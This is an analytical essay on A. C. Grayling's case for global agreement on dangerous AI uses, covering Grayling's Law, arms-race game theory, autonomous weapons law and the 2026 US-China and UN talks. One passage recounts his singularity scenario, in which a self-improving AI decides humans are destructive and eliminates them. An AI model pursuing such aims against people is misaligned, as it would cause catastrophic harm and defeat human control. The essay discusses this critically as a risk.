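# A. C. Grayling on the international governance of AI

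## Who Grayling is and which uses of AI he wants governed

Anthony Clifford Grayling, who publishes as A. C. Grayling, is a British philosopher. His academic work is in the theory of knowledge, metaphysics and philosophical logic. He taught at Birkbeck, University of London, until 2011, when he founded New College of the Humanities, now Northeastern University London. He has written around thirty books, many for general readers, along with newspaper columns on ethics, human rights, secularism and war.

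His claim about AI is a political one. Some uses of AI are dangerous enough to need control, he argues, and only an agreement across the whole of humanity can supply it, because any country that holds back alone will fear falling behind. He has made the case in pieces, over several years, and the pieces differ in how much weight they can bear:

- May 2017: Prospect's *The new ethics of war* (2017) is an essay that Grayling drew from his book *War: An Enquiry*. It deals with weapons, in more detail than he gives to any other use of AI in his articles and interviews.
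- July 2017: Ford (2017), in *AI & the Faustian Bargain with Technological Change*, posted an interview and billed it as Grayling's first public discussion of the subject, though the Prospect essay was already two months old. In the passage Ford quotes, Grayling calls self-teaching machines "an enormous dogs leg in human history", meaning a sharp bend.
- March 2021: Grayling (2021), in *Grayling's Law*, an article for the comment site TheArticle, laid out the argument of a book he was still writing. It is a compact statement of his position in his own words.
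- January 2022: RNZ's *A.C. Grayling* (2022) is New Zealand's public broadcaster's write-up of a radio interview. It mixes quotation with paraphrase, and the two are not equally good evidence of what he thinks.
- February 2022: Grayling (2022), in *For the Good of the World*, gave the argument its full length, with AI as part of a chapter on technology.
- September 2022: The Wheeler Centre's *A.C. Grayling* (2022) is a recorded lecture on the themes of the book.
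- 2024: Ganguly (2024), in *A.C. Grayling*, interviewed him in May for students at the University of New South Wales. Grayling and Ball (2024), in *Philosophy Has Been*, a short article with the philosopher Brian Ball, reappeared in August after a first outing on The Conversation. Jacobsen, in *Humanism, Dennett, and AI*, questioned him for The Humanist, an American magazine, probably in the same year.

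### Climate, technology and justice

In the subtitle of *For the Good of the World*, Grayling asks whether global agreement on global challenges is possible. Of the three kinds of challenge he identifies, he considers climate change possibly the most tractable, since people already know how to slow the warming and adapt to some of it, provided they share the costs. He considers technology mostly beneficial, but a problem where it endangers individuals or society. He wrote in 2021 that some potential uses of AI are the most acute examples of this problem.

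The third problem, justice, covers gender inequality, sexuality, the place of religion, the after-effects of slavery and genocide, civil liberties and poverty. Grayling sees these issues as connected because each regularly sets people against each other, and he thinks those quarrels explain why the world cannot deal with the other two problems.

In the 2021 article, Grayling argues that injustice keeps cultures and nations divided. Divided nations compete for wealth and military strength, and none wants to be left behind. Cutting emissions or forgoing a weapon requires a real sacrifice, which few governments will make in front of a rival. He calls the divisions "the hidden engine" of that reluctance. In the RNZ interview, he added a cause within each country, which is that large populations have no effective voice in making the laws they live under. RNZ reports that he blamed this deficit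 for governments' failure to act on the immediate dangers.

There is some truth in this, since injustice may make agreement harder, but a fairer world can hardly be a precondition. Rivals with plenty of injustice at home and between them have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply divided when they signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968. Grayling himself, in his Prospect essay, counts the efforts against chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as partial successes.

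The argument also creates a difficulty for him, because he calls justice the least urgent and most intractable of the three problems and thinks humanity is close to its last opportunity to act. If the two more urgent problems could not be solved until justice was achieved, the solutions would probably come too late.

### The dangers he names

Grayling wrote in 2021 that much of the anxiety about AI is "misplaced", an instinctive reaction to what is merely unfamiliar, though the real risks are great. In *For the Good of the World*, a review for the Glasgow newspaper The Herald, Macwhirter nonetheless complained that the book sometimes reads like "the sum of all newspaper and Hollywood dystopias". Its list of dangers is long, but Grayling is more confident about some than others, and some are much better supported.

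Grayling is surest about the need to govern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human oversight once activated. These weapons, with the human out of the loop altogether, are the ones that alarm him. His Prospect essay distinguishes them from two kinds over which humans keep more control. With a human "in the loop", an operator controls the weapon in real time, as crews in the United States do with Predator and Reaper drones. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can pick and attack its own targets, but a person watches and can override it. He is less troubled by ordinary drones, which he thinks are more selective than conventional bombing and so a less bad way of killing from the air.

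As evidence, he pointed in 2017 to weapons that armed forces already had and that worked partly on their own. The US Navy described its Phalanx gun system as able to search, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. Israel's Iron Dome intercepted rockets automatically, and Israel and South Korea had sentry systems that alerted a human monitor when they sensed a person nearby. He asked how long it would be before the sentries shot on their own. Governments developing such machines said they would not let them operate unsupervised, but he had little trust in that. He also holds that letting unsupervised machines make life-and-death decisions is inconsistent with humanitarian law, the international law that limits how wars are fought and protects those not fighting.

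By 2022 he was calling the investment in these weapons a "serious destabilising misapplication of technology", but his figures for that investment are inconsistent. In the 2021 article, he says six countries have put "hundreds of billions of dollars" into autonomous weapons. In the RNZ interview ten months later, he says all but India of those six are investing "hundreds of millions". The first figure is a thousand times the second, and he gives a source for neither. The case for worrying about the weapons doesn't depend on either figure, but neither is reliable enough to quote.

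Grayling treats loss of privacy as a real risk but says little about it. The 2021 article gives technologies that reduce civil liberties as an example of Grayling's Law, his claim that whatever can be done will be done if it brings advantage or profit to those able to do it. His most specific worry is about neuroscience, in particular better lie detection and devices that record what a person's neural circuits are doing. This is a strange emphasis, since much of the debate about AI and privacy is about surveillance, through cameras or phone data for example, that governments and companies can already carry out.

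He is equally firm that AI can damage democracy. He spoke to the RNZ interviewer of people undermining democratic processes through social media and the internet. According to Macwhirter, the book repeats newspaper reports that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that sold data analysis to political campaigns, was instrumental in the Leave victory in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, and that "AI won it for Leave". Macwhirter corrects this by citing the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who investigated for three years and found no reason to change her earlier view that the firm was not involved in the referendum campaign.

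Macwhirter also opposed Brexit, so his criticism is not partisan. It defeats Grayling's example, and Grayling needed a better one. It does less to weaken the general worry, which Macwhirter shares. He calls the manipulation of big data a danger and blames social media algorithms for spreading anger and division.

The figure for job losses associated with Grayling is wrong in several ways. RNZ reports him citing Oxford research that AI could leave 45 per cent or more of people jobless in the near future. The broadcaster was paraphrasing him, so the errors may not be his. The research is almost certainly the 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. When Frey launched a later book at the Oxford Martin School (2019), he traced the study back to conversations in 2012.

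Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of total employment in the United States was in the occupations most exposed to automation, meaning those that machines could potentially take over within some unspecified number of years. They did not estimate how many of those workers would end up out of work. An employer may keep a worker whom a machine could replace because the machine costs more or customers prefer a person, and a worker who loses a job may find another.

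In *Managing automation* (2017), the British think tank IPPR expected employment across the whole economy to be "reallocated rather than eliminated". Automation raises what each worker can produce, so some sectors need fewer workers, while demand for labour grows in other sectors and other kinds of job. The effect on a given sector depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how much more of its product people buy when the price falls. If they buy a great deal more, the sector may need as many workers as before.

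Grayling doesn't pick a side. In the quoted part of the interview he sets out the optimists' view, in which machines take over tasks and people keep the thinking work, and then the view of those who expect a big displacement, for whom 10 per cent out of work "will be the least of it". His neutrality was reasonable in 2022 and still is in December 2026. Nothing close to 45 per cent of people have lost their work to AI, but AI can now do far more office work than when Frey and Osborne made their estimate, and the new jobs IPPR counted on may not arrive in time, or in the right place, for the people who need them.

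The book's technology chapter covers brain implants alongside AI, although an implant need not involve AI. Doctors already use or are developing implants to control epilepsy, Parkinson's disease, traumatic memories and severe depression, and Grayling thinks it "a very short step" from controlling someone's mood to controlling the person. "This is actually happening," he told RNZ. That is true of the treatments, but he gives no example of implants being used to control people and only infers that someone will find this useful. He reasons the same way about the genetic modification of foetuses, which he expects to happen because some parents will be able to pay for it. He fears it will split humanity into the enhanced and the rest.

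The last item on the 2022 list, the singularity, is the closest to the films. Grayling uses the term for the moment when a system reaches a general, human-like intelligence, "only much greater". In his account, a system tasked with redesigning itself gets better at it with each round, so each round goes faster than the one before, until the system is vastly more intelligent than any person. In the worst case, it then identifies human beings as the most destructive thing on the planet and finds a way to get rid of them.

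He told RNZ that whether this will happen is "quite controversial", and he called the extermination a worst case rather than a forecast. Returning to the story with Jacobsen, he said there "has to be a risk" of a system reaching that question, but he left it to science fiction writers to say what the system might do next.

He also added a condition missing from the radio version, that the system turns on people only if it has directed itself to combat harm. Intelligence alone isn't enough, since a machine could work out that humans are destructive without aiming to do anything about it. The danger therefore lies in the system's aims, and a system with quite different aims could be just as dangerous if people were in its way. Grayling doesn't discuss this arguably more serious possibility in either interview.

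Grayling gave AI hacking more weight as a danger in 2024. When Ganguly asked him for the biggest challenge to human progress this century, he described a world trading network so fragile that one shock could bring it down. The possible shocks he named included AI hacking of nuclear power stations and airliners. He said hacking or a wider war would "almost certainly" be the most likely trigger, which is stronger language than he has used for the singularity. He had already warned in the Prospect essay that attackers might do more harm through power suppliers and other civilian networks than by bombing factories.

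### "Smoke and dust"

The Jacobsen interview, which contains Grayling's most cautious remarks on AI, appears to date from 2024. In it, Jacobsen says that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett "died recently", and Hutto's *Daniel C. Dennett (1942-2024)* dates his death to 19 April 2024. Jacobsen also places the conversation a little over eight years after an earlier one, apparently from 2016. The Humanist must have published the interview in or after April 2025, because Grayling mentions a book of his as out that month and an editor has added "that came out" in brackets beside it. Grayling's remarks on the state of AI therefore describe 2024.

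Grayling compares the arrival of systems like ChatGPT to a bomb that has just landed, with the smoke and dust still in the air. He expects many good things from the technology, but also many bad ones "unless we find sensible ways of managing it", and he sees few such ways emerging. The one harm he spells out is to education. He thinks its benefit comes largely from finding out, analysing and justifying things oneself, and that students who leave too much of that work to a machine will lose this benefit. He also expects AI to expand creative possibilities, including some that nobody can yet imagine.

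He says this about "all forms of AI", which is hard to reconcile with how certain he sounds about weapons. Perhaps he is more certain about weapons because they have a known purpose, whereas nobody designed chatbots to change how children learn to think.

Grayling does not want to leave it to the companies to work out how to govern AI. He and Ball were responding to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had announced that it expected AI to surpass human abilities within the decade and would devote a fifth of its computing resources to alignment, the work of making such systems behave in line with human values. They wrote that if the problem is as serious as OpenAI believes, it is social as well as technical, and lawyers, policymakers, philosophers and the people who use the systems all need a part in solving it. They added that many people already worry about the power of technology companies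 and its effect on democracy.

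## Why he thinks states and companies will resist agreement

Grayling blames self-interest and ideology for the world's failure to agree. His rule about self-interest is Grayling's Law, which he worded in 2021 as "Anything that CAN be done WILL be done if it brings advantage or profit ...". He added a corollary that he considers just as negative: "What CAN be done will NOT be done if it brings ...". *For the Good of the World by A. C. Grayling*, Heath's review for the Queensland Reviewers Collective, shows that he used the same wording in the book.

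The Law concerns people who gain by doing something, while the corollary concerns people who would lose by it and can block it, so the corollary doesn't follow logically from the Law. The two can also conflict. Suppose a company could make money from a surveillance tool that would embarrass the ministers who could ban it. By the Law the company will sell the tool, but by the corollary it won't. Grayling doesn't say which would prevail. That gap is useful to anyone hoping for an agreement, because a good agreement would give people the power to stop a dangerous technology that would harm them.

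### From advantage to deadlock

Grayling argues that if a technology is useful or profitable, some public or private body will develop it. In a 2022 talk in Sydney, transcribed as UNSW Centre for Ideas' *How to make a better world*, he said that the rich would edit foetuses even if it were banned.

One clinic anywhere in the world would be enough to make the Law true in that case. A ban that deterred 99 couples in 100 would not disprove the Law, but it would still prevent most of the harm. Most of the dangers on Grayling's list also grow with the number of offenders, so a ban that some people broke could still reduce them. Such a ban might not protect against the singularity, where a single builder might do all the damage.

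Other states and companies then follow because, Grayling writes, they "dare not risk being left behind". He told the Sydney audience that no nation can simply decline to develop autonomous weapons, because others will develop them and leave it at a serious disadvantage. Donald Trump expressed a similar view in July 2026, when he told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026) worries about this remark in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

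Companies are in a similar position. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Ghaffary and Curran, 2026) reported that this was on the condition that Anthropic's peers around the world agreed and that the slowdown could be enforced. Grayling's argument would lead one to expect that a company that wants everyone to slow down would still make its support depend on its rivals.

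The essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, challenge the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Grayling doesn't need that idea, only the claim that each side would lose by holding back alone. If the contest were zero-sum, his case for agreement would fail, because rivals couldn't both gain by holding back together. The objection is stronger if governments have exaggerated the loss from holding back alone, since a government that could live with coming second could wait.

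The last step in the argument, the corollary to the Law, is that stopping a technology would hurt those with the power to stop it. Grayling's usual example is Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Trump had the support of the coal industry and of coal miners, so a serious move away from fossil fuels would have hurt him. The same reasoning applies to AI. The Law explains why states develop autonomous weapons. A treaty against them is also possible, but the corollary explains why it doesn't get made, since it would need the consent of the states with the most advanced weapons to give up.

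With the Law in mind, Heath expects that agreement on these technologies would make the accord on climate "look like an international love fest". This is probably right, at least for weapons. A country that cuts emissions when others don't loses some money, whereas one that gives up a weapon when others don't may lose a war. Countries can also now profit from cutting emissions, through solar panels and batteries, and it is hard to think of a comparable benefit to an army from keeping a person in control.

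### "A pretty iron law"

Grayling contradicts himself, or nearly does, in the 2021 article. He writes that technologies of this sort will arrive "despite every effort to prevent or outlaw them", but also that humanity-wide agreement is necessary to guard against their misuse, and that a shared response to the world's problems "will require breaking Grayling's Law". If no effort can stop these technologies, an agreement to stop them is pointless. He was no more consistent in Sydney, where he called the law "a pretty iron law, which has to be broken".

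The Law covers the use of a weapon as well as its development, because using a weapon is also something that can be done and may bring an advantage. Grayling therefore can't make room for an agreement controlling use by saying that the Law covers only development.

The Law is compatible with the agreement Grayling wants only if it describes a strong tendency and allows exceptions. Read that way, it means that people usually take an advantage when they can, and that stopping them is difficult but possible.

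His other remarks are much more consistent with a strong tendency. He told Jacobsen that most people manage to control their impulses in ordinary life, and can sometimes give up a present satisfaction for a greater gain later. In March 2024 he said that states generally keep to treaties, while private actors who want money, status or fame are much less rational (RNZ, 2024). In his 2024 book on space, he praises the Antarctic Treaty, which has kept military bases off the continent since 1961. The Space Review quotes him calling the treaty "enduring and successful".

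A strong tendency is a weaker claim, though, and doesn't justify the word "will". Grayling can say that autonomous weapons are likely to spread unless governments act, which few people would dispute, but not that they will spread whatever governments do.

An agreement is compatible with Grayling's Law, under which people build things if they gain by it. Governments can therefore try to remove that gain.

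### Two states and a penalty

This example, which is not Grayling's, shows what taking the gain away would involve. Two states each decide whether to build a weapon. The table gives one state's score, and the other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Build** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, building raises the state's score from 3 to 4. If the rival builds, building raises it from 1 to 2. Either way the state gains a point by building, so both states build and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

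If the two states sign a ban, a state that builds anyway risks a penalty, P. Let d be the probability that inspectors detect the building and the penalty follows. The expected penalty is then d × P. Since building was better by one point before the ban, holding back becomes the better choice once d × P is greater than 1.

With a penalty of 3 points, the ban works if inspectors detect half of all cheating (d = 0.5). The average penalty is then 1.5, so a lone builder can expect 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If inspectors detect only a fifth (d = 0.2), the average penalty falls to 0.6 and a lone builder can expect 3.4, so cheating is again the better choice. Deterring it would then take a penalty of more than 5 points, which exceeds the difference between the best and worst scores in the table. When inspectors detect half, any penalty above 2 points is enough.

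AI is probably nearer the low end. According to Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, its output is hard to verify, and its capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't.

The corollary also applies to penalties, because somebody has to impose them. Those who punish a powerful state can lose trade, or suffer worse, so they may choose not to.

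The scores are open to challenge. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that expected more than one point of harm to itself from building such AI would hold back even without a penalty. But it would have to believe in the danger, and the argument hardly applies to autonomous weapons, whose makers expect them to harm someone else.

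### Could anything refute the Law?

Counting penalties as part of "advantage" makes the Law easier to accept but harder to test. If a state builds a weapon, a defender of the Law can say that the state saw an advantage in doing so, and if it doesn't, that it must have seen a greater advantage in holding back. Because the Law fits either outcome, it doesn't help predict which will happen. The corollary has the same weakness, because Grayling counts costs that are "economic or otherwise".

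The remedy is to define "advantage" in advance. Grayling partly does this when he distinguishes self-interest governed by principle, which he considers rational, from short-term self-interest that knowingly risks harm to others. If "advantage" means money, market share or military strength within a few years, then the Law can be false, and it has been false in at least one case.

Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in fridges and spray cans, were profitable to make. They also damaged the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and production of the gases for fridges and spray cans has almost stopped.

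States and companies could do this while still pursuing their own interests. Chemical companies found substitutes they could sell. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, they measured the rise in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

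The protocol is therefore a counterexample to the Law as a rule without exceptions, but it supports Grayling's view of what motivates governments. It is a poor guide to AI because training a model in secret releases no gas into the atmosphere that would reveal it, and no harmless substitute offers the same military advantage.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the company did not release the model for general sale because it was so good at hacking, and instead gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws was real. Anthropic seems to have passed up some profit by not selling the model to everyone.

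This doesn't count for much against Grayling. Anthropic had already built the model, and its restraint may have improved its reputation. The restraint was also brief. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). By then it also had competition. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* described both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "extraordinarily good hackers". Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a couple of months to patch their systems, which was worth doing, but it couldn't stop a rival from developing similar abilities.

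The talks between the United States and China test the corollary. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. A news report, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), called the summit "short on breakthroughs".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That comes close to what Grayling wants. But Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement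 released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

The two governments give up very little by talking, or by making an unwritten promise that neither can check. The corollary is about actions that significantly disadvantage those who take them, so nothing in these talks contradicts it. If the two governments gave up a weapon or let each other's inspectors in, that would be evidence against it.

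### Ideology as the second barrier

The talks are harder to reconcile with Grayling's claim about ideology. China and the United States differ in ideology more than most great powers do, yet they agreed to keep talking about a technology in which both want to lead.

He uses "ideology" to mean the political, social, moral and religious commitments that govern how whole populations, or influential groups within them, think and act. His main example is a religion that dominates a society. He thinks ideological conflicts have divided people at least as much as competition for wealth and power, and that ideology and the hunger for power usually reinforce each other. He said in the 2022 RNZ interview that people often cling to nationalism or religion out of fear and ignorance of what others might do to them or take from them.

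His examples include the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar and China's treatment of people in Xinjiang. They are good evidence that ideology leads to oppression, but they don't show that it prevents governments from agreeing about weapons. The two states in the illustration have no ideology, and they still build weapons. Two countries with the same religion and form of government could fail to agree for the same reason.

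Ideology can still make the problem worse. Suppose a government finds its rival's system so monstrous that it scores holding back alone at −1 instead of 1. If the rival builds, building raises the government's score from −1 to 2, so d × P would have to exceed 3 to make it hold back. If the government trusts the rival to keep the ban, d × P still only has to exceed 1. Hatred therefore matters most where there is little trust. This supports Grayling's search for values that both sides share, but not his treating ideology as a barrier equal to self-interest.

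Martin Wolf, a Financial Times columnist, reached a similarly gloomy view in June 2026 without relying on ideology. He concludes in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that they will probably fail. He takes part of his explanation from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson (2026) found little sign of an arms control agreement between the countries, and wrote that only money and physical limits constrained either race.

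Ferguson also argues that the American government leaves its companies unregulated largely because it is racing China. Grayling misses this connection when he puts "public or private agencies" under a single law. A government can regulate its companies, which no company can do to another, but it may choose not to because it fears a foreign rival. If Ferguson is right, Washington and Beijing have to reach an agreement before the companies can be effectively controlled.

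Wolf therefore proposes a disarmament treaty between the two countries, whereas Grayling wants agreement across humanity. A treaty between two governments is easier to reach than one among nearly two hundred, and it may be enough to start with for the most advanced AI, but not for autonomous weapons, which Russia, France and Britain are also developing. Wolf went further in a follow-up Financial Times column, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, arguing that rules for testing AI must apply globally because the companies are competing.

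Wolf thinks public worry about economic and social disruption might create room for regulation, and Grayling told RNZ that the approaching crisis might force people to think again. But fear of a rival makes a government keener to build AI, even if fear of the technology makes it keener to hold back, and a frightened public could push it either way.

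## The rules he would apply to weapons and AI systems

Grayling has worked out rules for only one use of AI, autonomous weapons, and he takes them from existing law. In the 2017 Prospect essay, he notes that humanitarian law doesn't mention such weapons, but that later additions to it require governments to examine whether any new weapon is consistent with the law. He appears to mean Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. He offers three tests for that examination: discrimination, proportionality and accountability.

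The tests matter most when the human is out of the loop, because a person in or on the loop can supply judgement that the machine lacks. In his Sydney talk, transcribed by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Grayling described a naval defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a person watches, ready to override it if the target is actually a holiday jet that has strayed off course.

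That safeguard is weaker than he suggests, because a human operator can do little to check a machine without enough time or independent information. In 2003 the software of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and little to go on beyond the software's reading. They fired, killing both airmen.

### Discrimination and proportionality

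Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to tell military targets from everything else. This is harder in some places than in others. A missile skimming towards a warship is hard to mistake for anything else, but a man with a rifle in a village may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his livestock.

Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. Suppose an enemy has put a rocket launcher on the roof of a block of flats. Whether destroying it justifies the likely deaths below depends on how much the launcher matters to the fighting that afternoon, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A machine could count the residents and still be unable to assess the launcher's military importance. Grayling also asks whether a machine could judge that it needs to fire at all.

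Specialists disagree about the answers. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a committee of experts who campaign for robot arms control, describes both views. Some authors hold that autonomous weapons cannot meet either duty. Others reply that even a limited ability to discriminate might reduce harm to civilians, and that human commanders will still decide which of these weapons to use and when. A commander could, for instance, confine a crude weapon to the open sea.

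Grayling's legal objection to unsupervised weapons supports a ban only on those that fail his tests, and some might pass. He reports that human rights organisations want to ban the whole class in advance, but he doesn't join them in the essay.

### Reading a soldier's intentions

Grayling's best example is the question "Is that soldier surrendering, calling for help, or threatening?" In Sydney he imagined a figure stumbling through dust and smoke with its hands raised, perhaps to surrender and perhaps to throw a grenade. What the machine may do depends on what the movement means. It may not attack a soldier who is surrendering, or one who is calling for help because he is too badly wounded to fight, but it may shoot one who is about to attack.

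He thinks a machine would need something like emotion to judge this well. He relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that a purely logical being such as Mr Spock in *Star Trek* would reason poorly. Damasio had studied patients whose brain injuries dulled their emotions but left their intelligence intact, and who then made disastrous decisions in ordinary life. Grayling infers that a machine would need some counterpart to compassion to apply humanitarian principles intelligently.

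Damasio's patients are evidence about how human brains decide. A machine might reach the same decision without emotion, just as computers beat every human chess player without it. Armies can stage surrenders and attacks in smoke to count how many mistakes a machine makes. A machine that made very few would pass the test of discrimination whether or not it felt anything, although a real enemy would soon learn to fool it.

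Compassion matters because it can lead soldiers to spare people whom the law allows them to kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, and a machine that obeyed it perfectly would have killed the man. Obeying humanitarian law therefore doesn't require compassion, contrary to what Grayling supposes, but armies that replaced their soldiers with machines would lose a kind of mercy that the law never demanded.

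Leveringhaus (2022) surveys three arguments against autonomous weapons: that they leave gaps in responsibility, that they are incompatible with human dignity, and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. Grayling makes the first argument explicitly. Orwell's decision illustrates the third well, and Grayling could have used it.

### Frightened soldiers

Soldiers are often frightened or angry, and some want revenge. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Human control also doesn't prevent terrible errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

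Ron Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued on such grounds that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because a machine doesn't need to protect itself.

Let p be the probability that the figure in the smoke is about to attack, A the harm if the attack succeeds, and W the harm of killing someone who was surrendering. If firing always stops an attack, it does less harm on average than waiting when p × A > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p > W ÷ (A + W).

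For a human sentry who would die in the attack, A and W are both one life, so firing does less harm than holding fire once an attack is more than 50 per cent likely. If only a machine is at risk, and its loss counts as a twentieth of a life, A falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to about 95 per cent, so the machine can wait until an attack is more certain.

Grayling can answer that somebody has to choose the numbers. An army that valued an enemy's life at a hundredth of one of its own would set W at 0.01, and its machine would fire whenever an attack was more than about 17 per cent likely. A machine guarding a barracks would also have human lives to protect, which raises A again. A fault in the software may also recur in every copy, unlike a single soldier's panicked mistake.

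Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further than Arkin's claim requires, concluding that autonomous weapons should replace people in war, but only if the weapons are "ethical". To meet that condition, a weapon would have to pass most of Grayling's tests. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. He finds the case that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support prohibiting them. Whether or not the weapons are evil in themselves, Grayling needs only to doubt that governments will hold back one that fails his tests, and the record gives him reason to doubt it.

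### Who answers for a mistake

Grayling asks whether the senior commanders, the programmers, the manufacturer or the government would be accountable if an autonomous weapon went "haywire". He values accountability because it restrains armies, since officers who expect to be held responsible for a massacre have a reason to prevent it.

A legislature could name the responsible person in advance. The law already makes manufacturers pay for some defective products without proof that anyone was careless, and a weapon's electronic log might be better evidence than the memories of exhausted soldiers. Grayling could accept much of this. He told Jacobsen that people's ethical obligations remain theirs and that "no amount of machinery removes their responsibility", so for him the problem can't be that nobody is responsible.

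Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment, though. War crimes prosecutors generally have to prove something about the accused's state of mind, and an officer who used an approved weapon in good faith may have intended nothing wrong. A government could make the officer liable anyway. Few officers would then want to use the weapon, which might be the restraint Grayling wants, but governments that want these weapons are unlikely to pass such a law.

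### What arms treaties have achieved

The history of arms control made Grayling pessimistic in 2017. His first example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed small exploding bullets. At the Hague in 1899, governments banned bombing from the air, with balloons in mind. They outlawed chemical weapons after the First World War and tried to limit nuclear weapons after the Second. He acknowledges that the last two efforts partly succeeded, but concludes that "belligerent technology cannot be contained".

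The Hague ban supports him, since it ran for only five years and several great powers declined to renew it. In 1911 an Italian airman dropped grenades on Ottoman troops, and Grayling notes that less than 40 years later Britain and America were bombing German and Japanese cities.

The later record is better than he concludes. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, under inspection, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 nine have them. Grayling also leaves out the closest precedent for banning a weapon early. In 1995 governments outlawed lasers designed to blind people before any army was known to have used them widely.

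Blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had other ways to win. Landmines have been harder to give up. Most governments joined the 1997 treaty against them, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave it because they feared Russia. Arms treaties can contain a technology, but they are weakest when governments expect to need the weapon.

In 2017, Grayling's remedy was fewer wars. He wanted more trade and cooperation across borders, economies that depended less on defence contracts, and television news that showed what weapons do to bodies. Above all he wanted justice, since "a fair world would be a far less conflicted one". He thought this more promising than trying "against all experience" to hold back technology with rules.

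In 2017 Grayling treated rules as second best, though he still wanted people to press for humanitarian restraint while wars lasted. By 2021 he was calling humanity-wide agreement "necessary". He doesn't explain the change. Both proposals rest on justice, first as a way to prevent war and then as a way to make agreement possible.

The later position is better. Preventing war is surely harder than banning one kind of weapon, and peace wouldn't stop anyone from using AI to spy on citizens or manipulate an election.

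### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they also attached the laser ban. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had already proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on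 AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and refused to admit observers, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

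Løvold describes how the text changed during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A group of government experts will report in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

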